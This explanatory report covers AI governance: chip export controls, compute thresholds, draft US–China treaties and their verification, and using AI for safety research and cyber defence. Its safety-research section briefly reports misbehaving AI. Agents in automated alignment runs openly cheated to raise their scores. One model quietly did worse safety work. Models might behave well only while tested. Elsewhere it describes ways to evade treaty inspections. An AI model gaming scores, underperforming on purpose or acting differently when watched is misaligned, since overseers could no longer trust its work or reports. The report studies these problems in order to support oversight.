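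Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points to weaknesses in the version of the act that a House committee passed in March. The Commerce Department could choose location signals, inspections or another method, and would have up to a year to require one. The inspections would be "periodic", so a company might know when to put missing chips back. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection about inspections is a good one, because random sampling loses most of its value if the owner knows when the inspector is coming.

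Hardware could also enforce limits. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless the owner regularly loads a new digital licence, and chips that can exchange data quickly only within a small group, which would make them poor at training large models. Some current chips can already prove what software they are running, but no company sells an AI chip with either of these limits.

Nvidia's experience with a simpler limit is discouraging. In 2021 it sold gaming chips that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by May 2022 miners had a tool that removed it from most of the others. A limit built more deeply into the hardware would be harder to remove, but a government with a few hundred thousand chips would also put more effort into removing it than the miners did. Foreign buyers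 might also refuse such chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, though Nvidia denied there were any.

### How a training threshold decays

No government caps the size of a training run. Existing thresholds, such as California's 10²⁶ FLOP, only determine which developers have extra duties. A cap would be simple to state but, like those thresholds, would protect less every year.

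Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three.

Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year, close to this example. At that rate, the requirement after three years would be 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with a range of 7 × 10²³ to 1.7 × 10²⁵ across their confidence interval.

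Lowering the cap each year would solve the problem in principle but make enforcement much harder. An H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in three months. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time needs about 32,000 H100s, while a run of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 1,200. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 would make about 620 clusters of the larger size or nearly 17,000 clusters of the smaller size. Inspectors would have to watch companies and universities that nobody now considers frontier developers.

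The November rule's threshold has the same weakness. A Chinese company that rented 760 H100s for three months could do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training without triggering the rule. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, that will be enough in about three and a half years to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today.

### Training at many sites and thinking for longer

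Rules for large data centres assume that training a large model needs one. The chips used for training normally have to exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a method in which each site works alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its results, so ordinary internet connections can be enough. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a model at sites on three continents. The training run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of California's threshold.

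A larger version could defeat a rule applied to each data centre separately. Forty-three unconnected sites with just under 760 H100s each could together do 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, if coordinating them didn't slow the work. BIS might consider these sites linked, but it would first have to find out that the same customer was renting all of them. Spreading the work would not hide the purchase of 32,000 chips, so a registry would be better than a limit on data centres for detecting this evasion.

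Developers can also improve results after training, by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and can recognise a correct answer, 45 independent attempts raise the chance to 90%. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. A training threshold doesn't count this compute. A model that was safe in its developer's brief tests may also be able to do more for someone with more chips.

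Controls on chips cover this better, because running a model also takes chips. A group that steals a dangerous model but has only a few hundred H100s can run far fewer copies than a group with a hundred thousand.

### Chinese chips

Export controls matter less as China makes more of its own chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, would have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of this capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could produce tens of millions of processor dies a year.

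Actual production has been far lower. American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, and its best chip that year was roughly as good as the H100. SMIC needs its capacity for phones and other products too, many of its chips are faulty, and China lacks advanced memory. A control on memory or on the machines that make it may therefore do more than another control on finished chips.

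Opponents of export controls, including Nvidia, argue that the controls help Huawei by giving it a protected market. This worry is reasonable in the long run, and it becomes stronger once Chinese factories can meet most domestic demand. But if Huawei can already sell every AI chip it can make, each Nvidia chip that China buys adds to China's total compute instead of replacing a Huawei chip.

### How many years of leverage?

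The figures above allow a rough estimate of how long chip controls could protect a slowdown. Suppose the leading developers stop at a fixed level of capability and an outsider keeps going, starting with a fraction of the compute first needed to reach that level. The outsider's compute grows by a third each year, the rate forecast for SMIC's capacity, and its methods improve at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate. The table shows how many years the outsider takes to catch up.

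| Outsider's compute at the start | Slow progress (halving in 14 months) | Central estimate (8 months) | Fast progress (5 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A tenth | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| A hundredth | 5.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The bottom row is the optimistic case. If chip-making countries kept a registry and shut down smuggling routes, a secret project might get only a hundredth of the compute it needed, which gives roughly two to five years. Carlsmith's guess of at least a few years for a large coalition fits this range. A pause would also reduce the spread of new methods from the leaders, so the slow column might be the right one.

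A sceptic can point out that China already has enough chips to match a leading American developer if it pools them, so the controls might delay a determined Chinese project by less than a year, or not at all. Progress could also be faster than even the right-hand column assumes if AI automates research.

The evidence seems to support at most one to three years for controls like the present ones with much better enforcement. The middle row is close to China's overall position, since the chips in the country come to about an eighth of what American cloud companies hold. No export control can reduce China's share to a hundredth while it has its own chip factories, so reaching the bottom row would require China's agreement.

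## International agreements and how they would be checked

An agreement between the United States and China could slow developers that neither country can reach through its own laws or export controls. Both governments would have to accept the limits, and each would need a way to check that the other was keeping to them. No agreement of this kind is in force, but researchers have drafted several. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In 2017, MIRI had hoped that a single project would end the acute risk period, but its governance team has since drafted a much more detailed treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for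 decades, until people can build it safely.

### What the MIRI draft requires

The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, which would start with those two members and act only if both consented. Other countries could join the agreement without joining the council. A technical body would coordinate the inspections. In an emergency, its director could change the compute limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

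The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Developers could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to an existing model. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² FLOP in a week, so the two governments would have to send inspectors to many ordinary company and university projects.

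Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site under continuous monitoring. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Countries would have 120 days to find and register all these clusters, although the draft's own timetable allows two years for those with fewer than 100 H100s. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the council could limit how many the factories make each year. If inspectors couldn't tell what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

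A compute limit alone would become less effective as methods improved. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, let developers spread training over many hidden sites, or improve AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

A government that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. A violation would first lead to extra monitoring and sanctions. If those failed or there was no time for them, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

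A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, the remaining members could still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms are much stricter than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea left before it tested a nuclear weapon.

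A challenge inspection needs the consent of the council, which consists of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused country no such veto, though no government has yet used the convention's challenge inspections. A Protective Action, by contrast, needs no vote beforehand, so a government whose request for an inspection had failed could sabotage a suspected site that no neutral inspector had seen. The two countries could close this serious gap by giving up the veto over inspections of themselves, or by agreeing to treat a refusal as evidence of cheating.

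One of the draft's assumptions is also weaker now than when it was written. Scher and colleagues let people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once a model could automate AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, and that use is harder to check. Anthropic now considers that AI has crossed the company's threshold for doubling the speed of AI progress. An agreement signed in 2027 would probably need much stricter rules on running models than the 2025 draft contains.

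### Looser limits

Two other proposals set the threshold for a ban a thousand times higher. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, first published in 2024) aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while licensing the development of weaker systems. *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) proposes similar licensing but would allow larger clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including these two and the MIRI draft.

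| | MIRI draft | *A Narrow Path* | Aguirre's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Training needs approval or a licence above | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Computing speed banned above | No limit at monitored sites | About 10,000 H100s | About 100,000 H100s |
| Computing speed regulated above | 16 H100s | About 100 H100s | About 1,000 H100s |
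| Ways of finding hidden sites | Satellites, power records, whistleblowers and others | Satellites, aircraft, power records | None listed |

The higher limit is much easier to enforce today. On the MIRI draft's assumptions about chip performance, a project would need about 32,000 H100s to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, but only 32 to exceed 10²⁴. This advantage will shrink if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. In the meantime, the higher limit also lets developers build more dangerous systems.

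The choice between halting and licensing depends mostly on whether anyone can judge if the next model will be safe. Scher and colleagues think nobody can, including regulators. They would rather limit capabilities than compute, but researchers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. If they are right, regulators who licensed a much larger model would be guessing that it was safe. But if regulators can learn to judge safety one step at a time, as Carlsmith's version of restraint requires, a permanently low ceiling gives up useful AI for little extra protection.

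Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, combines the two approaches. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes the plan as follows. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters.

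### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring chips at declared sites and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for dangerous training falls.

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. In the worst case, governments could stop production until they had a tracking system. Existing chips are harder to track. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If inspectors tracked every new chip, the number of hidden chips would not grow, and it should shrink as they wear out.

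Large data centres are easy to see from space. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. One researcher's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that.

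Electricity records have a similar limit. A constant 10-megawatt load distinguishes a site from offices and shops, which use less power at night, but aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. A 100-kilowatt load could belong to any of millions of ordinary businesses.

These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a determined government might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in four months. A site with 1,000 would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶. Current methods could therefore miss many violations that are not yet very dangerous, and might miss a few very dangerous ones.

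### Checking declared sites

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must also find out what the chips are being used for. Nuclear inspectors can often rely on physical measurements. For a 1987 missile treaty, experts built a detector that distinguished missile types by the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement reveals whether an AI system will do harm. Inspectors would have to check something simpler, such as how much training took place and which data and code it used. Someone else would then have to work out whether limits on those things kept people safe.

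*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between the chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three depend on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence services.

Inspectors could use sensors to audit a site's computing. The operator declares every job and keeps a record of its code and data. Inspectors pick some jobs at random and rerun parts of them on a secure cluster to see whether the results match. They then compare the total computing done by the declared jobs with the total implied by the site's power use. If the chips did much more work than the operator declared, the declaration is incomplete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests detecting undeclared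 chips in a similar way, by comparing a site's power use with an estimate of what its declared chips should use.

Small errors in estimating how much computing has been done matter at large sites. If the estimate for a site with 10,000 H100s could be off by 5%, the operator could hide the work of 500 chips, which would exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in 23 days. An operator might also write code that looks like a permitted job when inspectors rerun parts of it.

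Taps on the cables could record the data that chips exchange, which would make it harder to disguise a training run as ordinary use of a model. A cruder method is to connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, that would let people use existing models but not train large new ones.

Features inside the chips could in principle give the clearest view, because the chips would keep a signed log of their work. But China would have to trust chips designed in the United States, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Chips that aren't secure enough might need replacing.

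### People and research

The layers that depend on people are closest to ready. The MIRI draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also suggests paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report securities fraud 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

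These layers would matter most for the ban on research, because research leaves few physical traces. Scher lists 28 ways of enforcing or checking such a ban, including interviews, search warrants, auditors inside companies and automated reviews of computer code. He cites an analysis which found that about half of the new methods behind two leading models were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. However, researchers usually need more chips to learn whether an idea works at a large scale, which makes them easier to catch.

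Even an imperfect ban could slow research a great deal, because most researchers would obey the law and investors would leave. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. This estimate depends on research needing people. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable AI, which is few enough to monitor. But AI systems now do a growing share of the research, and they can be copied in minutes and would not defect from an illegal project as a human researcher might.

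These layers help most when they fail independently. If each independently had a 50% chance of exposing a secret project within a year, all six together would have a 98% chance. But a small, loyal team could cause whistleblowing, interviews and spying to fail together, so the true figure is probably lower.

| Layer | How ready it is | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Feasible now for new chips | Chips that owners hid or smugglers moved before tracking began |
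| Data centre inspection | Ready for known sites | Sites that nobody declares or suspects |
| Satellites and power records | Ready above about 10,000 H100s | Smaller or well-disguised sites |
| Power sensors and cable taps | Need research and testing | Jobs disguised as permitted ones, or too small to measure |
| Evidence from inside chips | Two to five years for secure versions, then time to install them | Older chips, and features that a government has secretly broken |
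| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Ready now | Small, loyal teams, and research by AI systems |

The estimate of two to five years comes from a 2024 report on chip security, and Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress in the year after the report. Less secure versions might take only months. Installation would take another year or two if engineers could refit existing chips, or perhaps four years if governments had to wait for new ones. Baker and colleagues give no date for the taps and sensors, but they expect that cheats could get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

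An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely on inspectors at each site, spies and the off switch. Most of the detailed work on sensors and chips concerns rules for thousands of chips running for months, while the MIRI draft regulates clusters as small as 17 chips. A higher limit, like the one in *A Narrow Path*, fits the available tools better, even if the MIRI draft's limit would be safer with perfect inspectors.

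### Secrets, sovereignty and force

Inspections can expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. A data centre may hold a company's most valuable models, its customers' records or military files. Gan cites an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. The MIRI draft would forbid inspectors to remove data from a training site and would allow more automated checks at sensitive sites. Baker and colleagues propose analysing the data confidentially on devices that both sides have examined.

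This is a good answer in the long run, but nobody has yet built and tested the devices. The draft also requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China. That reassures the two governments, but it would give an Indian or French company good reason to fear an inspection.

The objection about sovereignty is partly about whether countries could leave an agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that governments will want a plausible way out, since their views of AI's risks and benefits could change quickly. If an agreement leaves them too little freedom, they are more likely to break it. The MIRI draft lets a country leave only on terms that would end its AI industry, and the United States or China might well refuse to accept those terms in advance. But if leaving were easier, a country could prepare in secret, give notice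 and then race with a head start.

Governments could instead agree at the outset on when the limits will loosen. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that a condition which is easy to check is usually a poor measure of safety. A fixed date, for example, is easy to check, but its arrival doesn't show that AI has become safer. The MIRI draft suggests waiting until researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years. That would be a better measure of safety, but the US and China could easily disagree about whether the researchers had succeeded.

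Other countries would give up more than the two largest AI powers would. The council can amend the agreement by itself, and its changes bind every member, whereas changes to the Montreal Protocol's schedule need the support of two-thirds of the countries. In return, members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while non-members would struggle to get any. Pressure from the two largest powers, with sanctions if necessary, is expected to bring in nearly everyone else.

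The use of force is the hardest problem. Scher and colleagues cite attacks on the Iranian and Iraqi weapons programmes as precedents for Protective Actions, but neither country had nuclear weapons. A strike on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders who understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence, so the threat of force is for those who wrongly think it would benefit them. But a nuclear-armed country could have such leaders. Scher and colleagues also mention a less violent option, in which each side installs switches that can permanently disable the other's chips. These switches would be obvious targets for hackers or in a war.

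Gan studies a response that needs no force, in which the country that discovers cheating resumes its own development. This threat is more believable than an air strike, and it fits the logic of a stag hunt. But it works only if the country discovers the cheating in time to catch up, and in Gan's model the time available shrinks as the pause goes on. Both sides stop improving their AI but keep buying chips, so a country that cheats later in the pause can advance faster than one that cheats at the start.

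In the main example, the follower begins six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up by cheating. After two years it would need less than six, so monitoring has to be more intense. To catch 90% of violations within 12 months, inspectors need about a 17% chance of finding a secret project each month. To catch the same share within 5.7 months, they need a 33% chance. Gan assumes that each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the agreement, and on these figures the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

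The exact dates depend on invented values for what each country gains, and Gan presents them as an illustration. The mechanism seems right, though, and it shows why an agreement should limit chip production. If computing power stopped growing, this source of pressure would disappear. The model's results are worse for two powers with equal compute. A follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, so inspectors would have to work about 2.7 times as hard.

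### What governments have agreed

When President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for handling incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The agreement commits the two governments to talk but doesn't limit what either may build.

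They scheduled the next exchange for November. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that specialists at a Brookings Institution event in October had modest hopes for it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought a good result would be a regular dialogue and a way to discuss cross-border incidents. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was the wrong framework for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. His assessment is fair for 2026, but the lack of data is also a reason to collect it.

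ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Xi as wanting AI "always under human control". Trump had said earlier that month that "whoever wins with AI wins". Analysts told ABC News that substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, since both countries count on AI for economic and military advantage.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. The agreement extends a 2024 understanding between the two countries about AI and nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Even if fully kept, the agreement would not prevent a company or an army from training a superintelligence.

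The MIRI draft includes a possible path from the present to a full agreement, which gives some idea of how much is left to do. In the first stage, the two countries make joint declarations and start to track chips. In the second, they set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential lists of data centres, and announce large training runs in advance. The September and November agreements don't include chip tracking, the exchange of lists, or advance announcements. Binding limits come only in the third and fourth stages.

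Britain wants a broader agreement. In a speech on 30 November, published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. He promised to pursue it in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The compact is so far only a proposal and does not bind anyone, including Britain.

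The United Nations has a wider membership but little power over AI developers. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can assess evidence and the dialogue lets every country take part, but neither covers military AI or can impose rules. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them. In September 2026 the Council heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

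The UN has gone furthest on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, to start drafting international rules. Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

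## Using AI to strengthen institutions and defences

AI advances much faster than governments negotiate, so some researchers want to use AI to speed up the collective process. AI systems could do safety research, forecast dangers, help negotiators find agreements and repair insecure software.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes two competing feedback loops. In the dangerous loop, more capable AI speeds up AI research, which produces still more capable AI. In the protective loop, people use AI to improve safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. These improvements let them safely use more capable AI, which they then use to make further improvements. This approach works only if the protective loop outpaces the dangerous one or slows it down.

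The dangerous loop may not leave much time. Lermen (2026) cites OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who predicts a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI research will run without any human involvement by the end of 2028. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that learning to build superintelligence safely could take a huge amount of work, and that humans are too slow and too few to rely on if that work has to be done quickly.

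The benefit of using AI depends on how evenly it speeds up different parts of the work. Suppose that without AI, it takes 12 months to develop a new generation of models and 12 months to make it safe. AI then makes development four times as fast, cutting it to three months. It also makes half of the safety work ten times as fast, because the results are easy to measure, but doesn't help with the half that needs human judgement. The safety work now takes 6.6 months, so the developer has to either wait 3.6 months before each new generation or go ahead without finishing the safety work. Doubling the speed of the half that needs human judgement would save three months, whereas doing the measurable half instantly would save less than three weeks.

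### Choosing which tools come first

Forethought, a research organisation, thinks people can influence the order in which useful AI abilities arrive. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends tools for understanding a fast-changing situation, for coordination, and for reducing particular risks, such as automated safety research and better information security. Developers could speed these up by collecting the right training data or building ways to grade the results. Even a small speed-up could be crucial if it means a protective tool arrives before the danger it protects against.

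The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed something similar in 2002 under the name "differential technological development". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, revived the idea in 2023 as "d/acc", in which the d stands mainly for defence. He wanted to favour technologies that make attacks harder, partly because nobody would then have to decide who can be trusted with power.

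Defence also avoids the main difficulty of a stag hunt, which is that cooperating is only worthwhile if others do too. A hospital that repairs its software is safer whatever other hospitals do, whereas a company that slows down alone may just lose its customers. But many defensive tools also help attackers. For example, a program that finds software flaws is as useful to someone trying to exploit them as to someone trying to fix them.

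### Safety research

The best evidence that AI can speed up safety research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In the study, AI agents tried to fix ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores on several tests and tried again.

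Chen and colleagues made cheating difficult. The agents never saw the test questions, a monitor read their code, and they were not allowed to make the small model imitate a stronger one. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, so raising a model from 60% to 90% counted as three-quarters. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that made no progress on any one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

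For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's results on a test the agents didn't know about. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

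This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high by chance. That can't explain a 65-point gap, but the humans might have done much better with a few more attempts.

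All ten faults have tests that produce a score. AI is much worse at deciding which research is worth doing, which has no such test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would score this high about one time in 25, so even this result is weak evidence of skill. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

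Asking many AI judges would help if their mistakes were independent. Thirteen judges that are each right 60% of the time would then reach the human level of 77% by majority vote. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes how shared mistakes could make an unsafe system look safe, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the research. AIs that do research share training data and methods, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 1% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, and that assumption hides the flaw, the chance that they all miss it is at least 1%.

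People may also struggle to check the work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports on three projects at Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes full of jargon. Researchers who looked through them often formed wrong impressions, and the agents sometimes cheated openly to raise their scores. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

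Carlsmith would address some of these problems by using AI first for experiments with measurable results, including ones on how to supervise AI and detect scheming (pretending to be aligned to gain power). This order seems right. Developers could also plant known errors in research papers and count how many the AI reviewers catch. Such tests would be less convincing if the model might recognise them and behave well only while being tested.

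### Forecasts and agreements

AI forecasters have nearly caught up with the best humans on questions that resolve quickly. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and what happens (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026.

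Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction this way, but governments could ask for forecasts of earlier events, such as whether a developer will pass a capability threshold within six months. Reliable forecasts would help them choose triggers for a slowdown and start preparing before a trigger is reached.

The best evidence on AI in public deliberation comes from Google DeepMind's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, 2024), which tested an AI mediator on small groups of people in Britain. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question. The mediator drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and presented the likely winner. Members criticised that statement, and the mediator revised it. The groups became less divided, and participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's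 56% of the time. That advantage is modest, but an AI mediator can work with thousands of groups at once.

Forethought hopes that automated negotiation could help companies and countries find alternatives to racing and commit to them. For example, one company might accept a joint delay of up to four months and another up to seven, but neither wants to reveal its limit first. An AI mediator could receive both limits in confidence and report only that four months would suit both. No such mediator has settled a dispute between rival AI powers. Governments have more to gain by lying than the British participants did, and China would have reason to distrust a mediator built by an American company. The automated checks in draft treaties raise the same problem.

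### Repairing software before attackers break it

AI can already repair software without human help. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted.

Project Glasswing applied the same idea to software in everyday use. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at hacking, but gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. An Epoch AI review found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The selected defenders had a head start of about two months before Anthropic released a model of the same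 class to everyone on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In September OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A larger defensive effort is now under way in cryptography. Secure websites rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. The two most common systems are RSA, which depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses a different problem and much shorter keys. A large quantum computer could break both, so NIST, the US standards agency, has spent almost a decade vetting "post-quantum" replacements.

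AI had shown in July that it was good at this kind of work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview on HAWK, a candidate for a new post-quantum standard. The attack took 60 hours, cost about $100,000 and effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving 128 bits of strength divides an attacker's work by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. Nobody was using HAWK yet, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

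The next discovery affected cryptography already in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to make public and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish the methods or name the algorithms. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

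The news had spread in stages. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard it from the United States through classified channels. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the head of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, as saying the company had also received a briefing.

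On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The NSA and two other agencies also said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, eight companies, including Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). A day later the NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. NIST promised a faster schedule for retiring older algorithms, according to Johnson's *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (2026), and Google announced a deadline for its Chrome browser.

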